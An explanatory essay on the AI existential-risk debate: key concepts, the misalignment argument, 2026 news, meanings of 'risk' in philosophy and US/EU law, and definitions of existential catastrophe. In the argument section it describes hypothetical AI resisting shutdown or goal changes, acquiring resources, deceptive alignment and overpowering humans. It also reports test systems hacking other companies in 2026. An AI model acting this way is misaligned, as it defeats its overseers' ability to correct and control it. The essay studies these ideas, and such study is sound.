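# The Debate over Existential Risk from AI: Definitions, Acceptable Risk and Objections

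## The argument for existential risk from AI, and how it became a public dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or, on broader definitions, the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People who hold the existential-risk perspective think that this danger is serious and that reducing it should be a priority. For a long time, the idea was discussed mostly by novelists, filmmakers and a few academics. Since 2023, company heads, Nobel laureates and politicians have argued over it in public, and in September 2026 news sites and cable shows covered it heavily.

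*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that proponents of the argument for existential risk have written books and academic papers, while critics have mostly answered in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Hardly anyone has set out the criticism premise by premise. To see which premise a critic rejects, readers need the argument itself and a few terms.

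### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks. An AGI could learn chess, draft a contract and plan a laboratory experiment, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The best chess programs beat every human player but are far from superintelligent, because a superintelligence would need a comparable lead in engineering, persuasion, military planning and nearly everything else.

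Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system that developers trained by reinforcement learning to win a boat-racing video game. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The developers used in-game points as the reward, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, but the system steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and never won the race. Even a well-chosen reward can fail, because training cannot cover every situation. Another system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to an environment without monsters, it went on collecting shields.

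The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The usual example is a superintelligent system whose only aim is to make paper clips. Its skill at planning would not lead it to think the aim foolish. Bostrom's case for the thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at finding the best means to any given end.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. For example, an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems would not value money for its own sake, but money would pay for research assistants and computers, and being shut down would stop it from proving theorems. Bales and colleagues add that the claim covers a wide variety of goals, but not all of them. An agent that aimed to do nothing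 would have little use for money.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. An AI that is better than its own engineers at designing AI could design a successor that is better still, and the successor could do the same. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, starting from a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Vold and Harris (2021) note in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that the loop could in principle begin with a less capable system. Bostrom thought a "seed AI" able to improve its own architecture would be enough.

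Bales and colleagues stress that the argument assumes only that AI systems will be very good at tasks that help in gaining power and will act in ways that advance some goal. It does not assume that they will be conscious or have humanlike desires, although words such as "seek" and "want", which are common in this literature, can suggest otherwise.

### Two routes to catastrophe

One risk is that people might use AI to do enormous damage, deliberately or by mistake. Biological and chemical weapons are the usual worry. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI system built to design medicines so that it would propose chemical weapons. It generated thousands of candidates, some potentially deadlier than known agents. Language models could also give many more people access to expert knowledge. In September 2026, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday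 scenarios*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company added that such research could also lead to better vaccines, which is partly why misuse is hard to police.

The other route is misaligned AI, a system that has goals of its own and is capable enough to pursue them against human opposition. Most of the philosophical literature and most of the dispute concern this route. It usually presupposes AGI or superintelligence, whereas the misuse route requires only a powerful tool and people willing to use it for harm.

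The word "accident" can be confusing because writers use it differently. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse. Vold and Harris call a risk accidental when a system behaves in unintended ways, which includes misaligned AI, and they treat arms races between states as a further, "structural" kind of danger. It is less confusing to ask whether a person's goals or the system's goals drive the disaster.

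### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues lay out the misalignment route as a sequence, Vold and Harris as formal premises, and Bales and colleagues as answers to four questions. Put together, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that his food did too. Any instruction or reward may leave out something its author cared about, as the boat race shows on a small scale.
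2. Greater intelligence does not correct the mistake. By the orthogonality thesis, a system can become extremely capable while keeping a goal that people would regard as pointless or terrible.
3. Whatever the goal is, some means serve it. By instrumental convergence, the system will tend to preserve itself, acquire resources, improve its abilities and protect its goal from alteration.
4. AI comes to exceed human abilities, perhaps quickly, through an intelligence explosion. There are slower ways for AI to gain power. Software is cheap to copy, so capable systems could become very numerous and cooperate, and people might hand over power because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones.
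5. People notice that the system is not doing what they meant, and try to shut it down or change its goal. Either would defeat the goal it has now, so it resists.
6. The system prevails. With a large advantage in planning, speed and persuasion, it anticipates what people will try and counters it, and they cannot regain control.

The usual argument that loss of control could lead to extinction is that an AI would compete with people. Even without any hostility towards them, it might disempower people to stop them interfering, or take over resources they need to live.

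Bales and colleagues give several reasons why someone might build such a dangerous system. Some developers may not believe in the danger, just as some people are unconcerned by climate change. Competing companies and governments may skimp on safety. A system might also show deceptive alignment, appearing safe during development but becoming dangerous after release, so that nobody recognizes the risk in time.

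Vold and Harris conclude from their version of the argument only that it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat, and they decline to attach probabilities. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments as aiming at plausibility. A reader can accept every step as possible without knowing whether the outcome is likely.

### From Good to September 2026

The worry that machines might take control is older than the detailed argument for it. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned that people should expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. In 1965 Good proposed a way this could happen. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would have certain "drives", including one to improve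 itself, unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom stated the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses explicitly in 2012, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* became the standard statement of the case.

Large-scale public argument began in 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about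 all three could sign it. Objections came quickly, including from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called the talk of existential threat a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies.

By the summer of 2026, people worried about existential risk from AI and their critics had real incidents to argue over. In July, a system that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems. Also in July, over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the most advanced work, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

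On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

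Some of the alarm went beyond what the two men had said. Coxon reported a belief that AI *could* kill everyone by about 2030, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability for a longer period, and *'AI could kill all humans'* in the Financial Express made clear that the figure was his own and not Anthropic's. Neither man was describing the AI systems of the day. Coxon feared an intelligence explosion, but he told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

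The posts contained no new arguments, and the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, found it odd that they caused such a stir. They did provide evidence of what people inside the companies believe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that these people hold the belief but thinks they are wrong. He doubts that technical skill brings much understanding of how the wider world works, which seems fair. Coxon and Hubinger are good witnesses to opinion in their laboratories, but their testimony does not make any of the six steps true.

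### Who denies what

People who accept the argument disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, regard extinction as the default result of building superintelligence. Others think catastrophe is unlikely but want people to study the risk and reduce it.

Some critics deny that a highly capable AI would have dangerous goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that any AI generally intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals, and so might abandon an arbitrary one.

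Marcus objects at a later step in the argument. He presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually, though he does not think machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if machines had both superintelligence and a motive to take over, he says, nobody has explained with any sophistication how that would lead to the death of every human being.

Another camp blames people. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that the systems in the summer's hacks never left their handlers' control; the handlers encouraged the behavior and then stopped watching. The commentary relies mainly on Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Its argument rejects the misalignment route but does little to counter the misuse route, which involves careless or malicious people from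 the start.

Vermeer also objects to the forecasts, which he calls "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complains in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She says concrete technical dangers, such as the use of AI in operating nuclear systems, need rigorous evaluation.

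Other critics raise objections that don't depend on the numbers and could hold even if catastrophe were possible. Gebru and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wanted attention on the problems AI already causes. Ball objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx suspects a commercial motive.

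Some people remain undecided. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He describes the debate as layers of objection and rejoinder, and admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer, which holds those that occur to anyone on first hearing the idea.

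### Four claims

Much of the confusion comes from treating four claims as one. The most modest claim is that an existential catastrophe from AI is possible. Supporting it requires describing a coherent path from capable systems to disaster, but not estimating how likely that path is. A further claim is that the probability is high enough to act on. Supporting this one requires judging how likely the steps on the path are, and Vermeer and Khlaaf doubt that anyone can do so.

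Calling the risk unacceptable is a different kind of claim, because it involves values as well as facts. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But people accept some danger from all three, under rules and in return for benefits, so anyone judging AI's risk has to say what AI offers in return and who has agreed to bear the danger.

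The remaining claim is that the risk deserves attention alongside the harms AI already causes. This claim is about how to divide money, research and political effort, and people can accept it without thinking extinction is likely. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

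## What "risk" means

Statements about "AI risk" can refer to such different things that readers can't infer much about one from another. Hubinger was giving a probability when he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. California's legislators wrote "catastrophic risk" into law to mean possible incidents that might injure as few as 51 people.

### Five senses of one word

In technical writing the word has several established meanings. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, listed the five most common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the same five. Suppose a company releases an AI model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. Suppose also, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the chance of a resulting pandemic within ten years is 2% and that the pandemic would kill a million people.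 "Risk" could then mean:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not happen. "A pandemic is one of the risks of releasing this model."
2. The cause of such an event. "This model is a risk to public health."
3. The probability of the event. "The risk of a pandemic is 2%."
4. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the severity. "The risk is 20,000 deaths", because 2% of a million is 20,000.
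5. The fact that someone is deciding under known probabilities. "The company is deciding under risk", as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel.

Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but the use of "risk" to mean expected harm entered risk analysis only in 1975, with an influential American study of nuclear reactor safety. This is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguistic evidence indicates that technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how people use the word outside technical work.

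People who agree about AI can still argue about its risk, because "risk" can mean either the probability of a harm or that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Two researchers might both think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. One has the probability in mind and tells a reporter that the risk is small. The other multiplies it by the 8 billion people alive, gets 8 million expected deaths, and says the risk is enormous. No evidence about AI could settle their argument, because they hold the same beliefs about AI. They may still disagree about what to do, but to find out, they would first have to clarify what each of them means by "risk".

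Confusing the event with its cause leads to similar misunderstandings. The Los Angeles Times commentary blamed the summer's hacks on careless handlers. Someone who concludes that "people are the risk, not AI" is making a claim about causes, and could still agree with the other side about which disasters might happen and how often. The decision theorist's sense of "risk" is probably the most misleading to the public. A specialist who says that building superintelligence "isn't a decision under risk" means that nobody knows the odds, but the public could take it to mean that there is no danger.

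### Two formulas

The simplest working formula is the one behind expected harm:

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity}$$

Another formula splits the severity in two. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applied it to the September alarm:

$$R = H \times E \times V$$

Here *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* (exposure) is the value of what the hazard could harm, and *V* (vulnerability) can be read as the share of that value the hazard would destroy. Benthall calls risk "the probability of loss" just before introducing the formula, but the formula gives an expected loss, which is a different sense of the word.

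For example, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone releases an engineered virus in the next decade, that 8 billion people would be exposed to it, and that it would kill 1 in 1,000 of them. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths. A vaccine programme that halved the vulnerability would reduce the toll to 40,000, as would halving the chance of a release.

Benthall's complaint follows from this arithmetic. In the pandemic scenario, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI matters because it makes the virus easier to create. If a rogue AI system set off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard would be the weapons. He finds it strange that people are alarmed about AI when they could be alarmed about weak epidemiology or stalled disarmament. He also argues that if such viruses are feasible, somebody might invent one a little later without AI.

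He is right that defences against the virus matter as much as safeguards on the model. His point about timing is weaker, because a delay is useful if vaccines and surveillance improve in the meantime. AI might also let many more people attempt the work, which would raise *H* in every later year as well as bringing the date forward.

The formula also fits misaligned AI less well. Engineers developed this kind of thinking for hazards like floods and earthquakes, which do not seek out weak points as a capable system working against people would. Such a system's abilities would affect both *V* and *H*, so nobody could estimate the factors separately and then multiply them. Benthall considers this possibility in response to Hinton's remark on the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. He argues that vulnerability to domination is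 a question for social scientists and researchers who study complex systems. They could examine, for instance, how easily people could sabotage the supply of energy and components to such systems, and who would pay the running costs.

### What expected value hides

One imaginary AI system has an 80% chance of causing accidents that kill 1,000 people. Another has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives 800 expected deaths for each system.

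If severity is measured in deaths, someone who strictly follows expected value has to call these equally bad. That person weights each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the best total, which the reference article *Risk Ethics* describes as the standard utilitarian approach. Under this rule, a 1 in 10 chance of killing a person is five times worse than a 1 in 50 chance.

Both systems kill 800 people on average, but neither would kill 800 in practice. The first will probably kill a thousand, and investigators can then find the fault and correct it. The second will almost certainly kill nobody, but if it does go wrong, nobody will be left to investigate. The average leaves out that difference, as well as who chose to run the system and who had to live with it.

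The result also depends heavily on what "severity" includes. Counting only people now alive gives 800. Benthall notes that the exposure in extinction arguments can include all the human life that would otherwise follow until the sun burns out. Counting those lives makes the second system worse by an enormous factor. Whether to count them is a moral question that multiplication cannot settle.

Probabilities also differ in how well they are supported. A figure like 80% could come from a long record of similar accidents, but no such record can support a figure like 1 in 10 million for the end of humanity. If the true value were 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths rather than 800. The figures alone don't show this difference in reliability. For reasons like this, several philosophers have criticized the technical definitions as too narrow for judging risks. Psychologists have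 found that people's sense of how serious a danger is depends on things the usual measures leave out, such as whether they have any control over it.

### When nobody knows the odds

Decision theorists say that a person decides "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available. Some reserve "ignorance" for cases where there is no information about the probabilities. Partial knowledge is often an interval, such as a chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.4. Hubinger's "above 10%" is also an interval, though a very wide one.

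In ordinary speech, uncertainty is about what a person knows, while risk depends on the actual danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because the snake has no poison. Similarly, a person's 10% estimate for AI catastrophe describes what that person knows and believes. The actual danger could be much greater, or there could be none.

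Strictly speaking, probabilities are known only for dice, coins and similar textbook devices. Treating any other decision as one under risk, meaning one with known probabilities, is a simplification. It works well for a machine part with a long service record and less well for a new kind of part whose failure rate experts have to guess. It must work even less well for superintelligence, which has no service record.

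Khlaaf's complaint about the lack of quantifiable evidence is fair if the question is what science has shown, but it doesn't automatically justify waiting for better evidence, because a decision about precautions can reasonably rest on less. Suppose an airline cannot tell whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect. Science normally puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that something exists, and by that standard nobody has established the defect. The airline should still delay the flight. The engine is an easy case, though, because a delay causes only small losses. Restrictions on a suspect chemical cause larger losses, and people argue fiercely over how much evidence should trigger them. Halting AI development would cause far larger losses than delaying a flight.

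Engineers have long worked with dangers they cannot put numbers on. They commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the greatest expected load, which gives some protection even against events nobody thought of. They have also learned to distrust very small calculated probabilities. If a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them together. An AI developer who multiplied the failure rates of several safeguards would likewise underestimate the risk if one deceptive system could get past them all.

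A few philosophers have tried to define risk without probability. On Duncan Pritchard's "modal" account, an event is risky if it happens in a close possible world, which roughly means that little would have to change for it to occur. This explains why near misses frighten people, and perhaps why the summer's hacks did. But it is unclear how to measure closeness, so the account would be little help to two people who disagree about how near the hacks came to something worse.

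### Definitions in law

The European Union's AI Act defines risk much as the engineers do. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity" of the harm. This definition does not require multiplying the two, so a regulator could give extra weight to the worst outcomes and still follow it.

The Act uses a separate term, "systemic risk", for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. To qualify, a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the models. The definition sets no minimum death toll or probability. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's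 explanatory preamble, lists examples ranging from major accidents to the dissemination of false or discriminatory content. The EU revised the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, does have numbers. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

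- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" itself uses the word "risk", and gives no figure for how probable a "material" risk has to be. The single-incident condition leaves out harm that builds up gradually, however large the total. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes lawful military use.

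New York at first set a different threshold. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally referred to "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). (The comparison gives California's figure as "50+ deaths" and omits injuries, so its New York figure may be abbreviated too.) Some descriptions of the law still give that threshold, but an amendment has replaced it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the thresholds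 of 50 people and $1 billion, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the two states' death threshold requires, and the property test can be met without any casualties. So a company could report a substantial "catastrophic risk" to California without implying anything about human survival, and a legislator could vote for either law while thinking the extinction argument is nonsense. These thresholds are sensible for a reporting duty, since a state would want to hear about an incident long before it threatened humanity, but they are a poor guide to what Hubinger or Yudkowsky is worried about.

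### Loose talk on both sides

Outside the statutes, people rarely say exactly what their terms cover. Swoboda and colleagues collected cases in which both critics and proponents use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing between them.

Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI, does not clearly separate lethal weapons, fatal outcomes for individuals and structural violence when she discusses them in her book *Unmasking AI*. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. This confuses how bad a harm is with how soon it might come. Coxon feared something both existential and close, which Gomez's distinction leaves out.

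Proponents are no more careful with these terms. In an article on AI and catastrophic risk, Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors use "catastrophic" and "existential" in an overview of catastrophic AI risks without explaining how they differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in a paper's title whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk but, on Swoboda and colleagues' reading, never defines the term, though the scenarios he discusses end in extinction. These few examples can't show how common the problem is, but the writers are prominent, and several were writing at length and had time to choose their words.

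The looseness can make a claim hard to test. If a forecaster predicts a "catastrophe" and an AI-assisted cyberattack then does $2 billion of damage, the forecast could well be right by California's standard but would be wrong by Bengio's apparent usage. Benthall makes fun of the AI researcher Samuel Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" because he cannot think what would be similarly bad. Philosophers have suggested candidates, including a permanent collapse of civilization and a dystopia from which humanity could never recover.

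## What counts as an existential catastrophe

The usual reason for classing a permanent dystopia with extinction is that either would ruin humanity's future for good. Writers express this idea in different ways, and whether some frightening futures count as existential catastrophes depends on the wording.

### The competing definitions

The standard definition goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they would affect and how badly. A disaster is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, death and life imprisonment are both terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

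In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition to require that extinction be "premature", and he reworded the alternative as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why a definition needs "premature". Humanity will eventually die out, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, and extinction at that point would hardly count as a catastrophe.

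In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because it would destroy that potential. Ord distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a world whose civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

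Greaves prefers to drop the word "potential" and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys most, or at least a large part, of humanity's expected value.

Swoboda and colleagues propose that in the AI debate "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, because people in the debate mostly talk about extinction. Specialists rarely use the term so narrowly. Vold and Harris found that most specialists consider extinction sufficient to make a catastrophe existential, but found only one writer who also considered it necessary. Some specialists go further than Bostrom and include "suffering risks", which are risks of vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far.

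One advantage of the narrow definition is that people with different values can apply it and get the same answer. Whether humans have died out is a question of fact, but whether they have lost their potential depends partly on what is worth having. Greaves notes that some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative terms, and that extinction definitions are the only existing ones that avoid them.

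Definitions based on extinction also need care. If humans slowly evolved into a different species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nothing terrible need have happened. If people abandoned an uninhabitable Earth and lived equally well elsewhere, the loss of life on Earth wouldn't be an existential catastrophe either. Greaves therefore suggests that the best such definition would refer to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

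### What "potential" means

Ord's definition depends on what "potential" means. Potential can't be the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship that has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has kept all its potential. Taken literally, the reading wouldn't even count extinction as a loss of potential, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom.

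Greaves also rejects the alternative of asking how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. Many of the futures people worry about are bad because people won't act wisely, and assuming that they will leaves those futures out.

The remaining option is to count every possible future in proportion to its probability. But "potential" then just means expected value, so Greaves thinks it less confusing to say so. Leaving aside the requirement that the loss be permanent, and simplifying her notation, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

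$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

Here *V* is the value of the future and *E*[*V*] is its expected value on present evidence. *E<sub>C</sub>*[*V*] is what the expected value would be if *C* happened, and *E<sub>X</sub>*[*V*] is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The symbol α stands for "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

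Suppose, for example, that immediate extinction has a value of 0, the present expected value is 100, a lasting dictatorship would be worth 0, and overthrowing it would restore the full 100. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow then has an expected value of 1. The loss is 99, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whichever threshold one picks.

The formula depends on what *C* would cause, which may differ from what it would reveal. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and people still hope to overthrow it. If they discovered the truth, their expectations would collapse, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took over.

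An existential catastrophe could also be defined by how much value an event actually destroys, rather than by how much expected value it destroys. Greaves regards this as a reasonable alternative, but it has odd results. Nobody could be certain that a takeover was an existential catastrophe until it was clear that the regime would never fall. Helping someone across the road could also turn out to be one, if the small delay changed who was born and one of those people founded a permanent tyranny a century later.

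All the broad definitions require a theory of value, and Bostrom showed how much can depend on it. Many people alive now would like to live to see a much better world. If a future must include most of them to count as "desirable", then even a smooth transition to a wonderful civilization eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. Bostrom left that problem unsolved. Greaves's formula also relies on the assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers deny this, for instance because of what humans do to other animals, and they would need a different benchmark.

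### Four test cases

Bostrom and Greaves both discuss dictatorship, and Greaves discusses AI successors. The other verdicts in this table are what the definitions seem to imply.

| Case | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves | Extinction only (Swoboda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills 99% of people, but the survivors can recover | No | No | No, if recovery is likely enough | No |
| A global dictatorship lasts forever | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
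| People live comfortably but have no control over their future | Depends on what is valuable | Depends on what is valuable | Depends on what is valuable | No |
| Flourishing AI successors replace humans | Probably not | Probably not | No, if enough beings have good lives | Yes |

A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive. It would be by far the worst event in history, but none of the definitions would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering across the planet falls into a lesser category. Bostrom did say that a risk humanity could endure can still be unacceptable, and one of his examples is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. Many writers call disasters of this kind "global catastrophic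 risks". The objection seems right as a warning about funding and attention, because a label like "existential" can make everything else look minor. But whether humanity can recover is an important difference, and it is useful to have a word for it.

In practice nobody would know whether the survivors could recover. Bostrom points out that they might not find enough easily accessible coal, oil and minerals to rebuild an industrial civilization, although surviving records of today's technology would help. On Greaves's definition, whether the disaster is an existential catastrophe depends on the chance of recovery. Suppose that humanity either recovers fully or ends up with nothing of value. If the chance of recovery is 80%, the expected loss is 20 of the 100 units, and the disaster isn't an existential catastrophe. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 70 units, which is enough to count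 at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold.

Permanent dictatorship is the most serious omission from the narrow definition. Bostrom and Greaves both imagine regimes that last because technology, such as advanced surveillance or powerful AI, protects them. AI in particular might therefore make this outcome possible, but anyone who reserves "existential" for extinction has to discuss it under another name. That is easy in a philosophy paper, but if a survey used the narrow definition to ask experts for the probability of "existential catastrophe", their answers would not include the risk of permanent dictatorship.

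It is harder to say whether humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe if AI systems run the economy and every government, and people are healthy and entertained but can't change anything important. Bostrom mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example of a static society that permanently holds humanity back. Someone who cares only about happiness may see little wrong with such a world, while someone who values self-government may think humanity has lost most of what mattered. Even people who care only about happiness could disagree. If a free humanity would have settled other planets and the AI systems keep everyone on Earth, far fewer happy people will ever live. Whether that is a loss depends on how much weight potential future people should get.

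The verdicts are reversed for AI successors. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe, as long as the replacements are intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences and to live well or badly). Even replacement by an AI without experiences might not be a catastrophe if that AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives. Bostrom's wording mentions intelligence but not sentience, so it is less clear how it applies to a civilization of intelligent machines without experiences. Ord writes "humanity", but Greaves says he means roughly what Bostrom means by Earth-originating intelligent life. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise takes Ord's definition to cover humanity's "descendants".

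This means that, on the broad definitions, someone could predict that AI will kill every human being without predicting an existential catastrophe. Most people would find that grotesque. Those definitions concern only the value of the long-run future, and killing eight billion people would be an atrocity whatever came afterwards. Still, the extinction-only definition is closer in this case to what worries ordinary people, and probably to what most signatories of the 2023 statement wanted to prevent.

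The "broad" definitions include a dictatorship under which everyone survives, but exclude some futures in which everyone dies. The probability of an existential catastrophe under these definitions could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of human extinction.

### Sudden and gradual routes

Most stories about AI catastrophe have a dramatic turning point, when a superintelligent system escapes or strikes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis: abrupt, large-scale events lead to extinction or to an unrecoverable decline. She quotes Ord, who says that he uses "catastrophe" in the sense of "a single decisive event". Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, on which AI could bring about the same result like this:

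1. AI causes many harms that are serious but nowhere near existential. Kasirzadeh's list includes disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, leaks of personal data, discrimination and the loss of jobs to automation.
2. The harms interact. For example, people who have stopped trusting official information may ignore instructions during a cyberattack on the power grid.
3. Democratic institutions, markets and social trust gradually become less able to absorb shocks.
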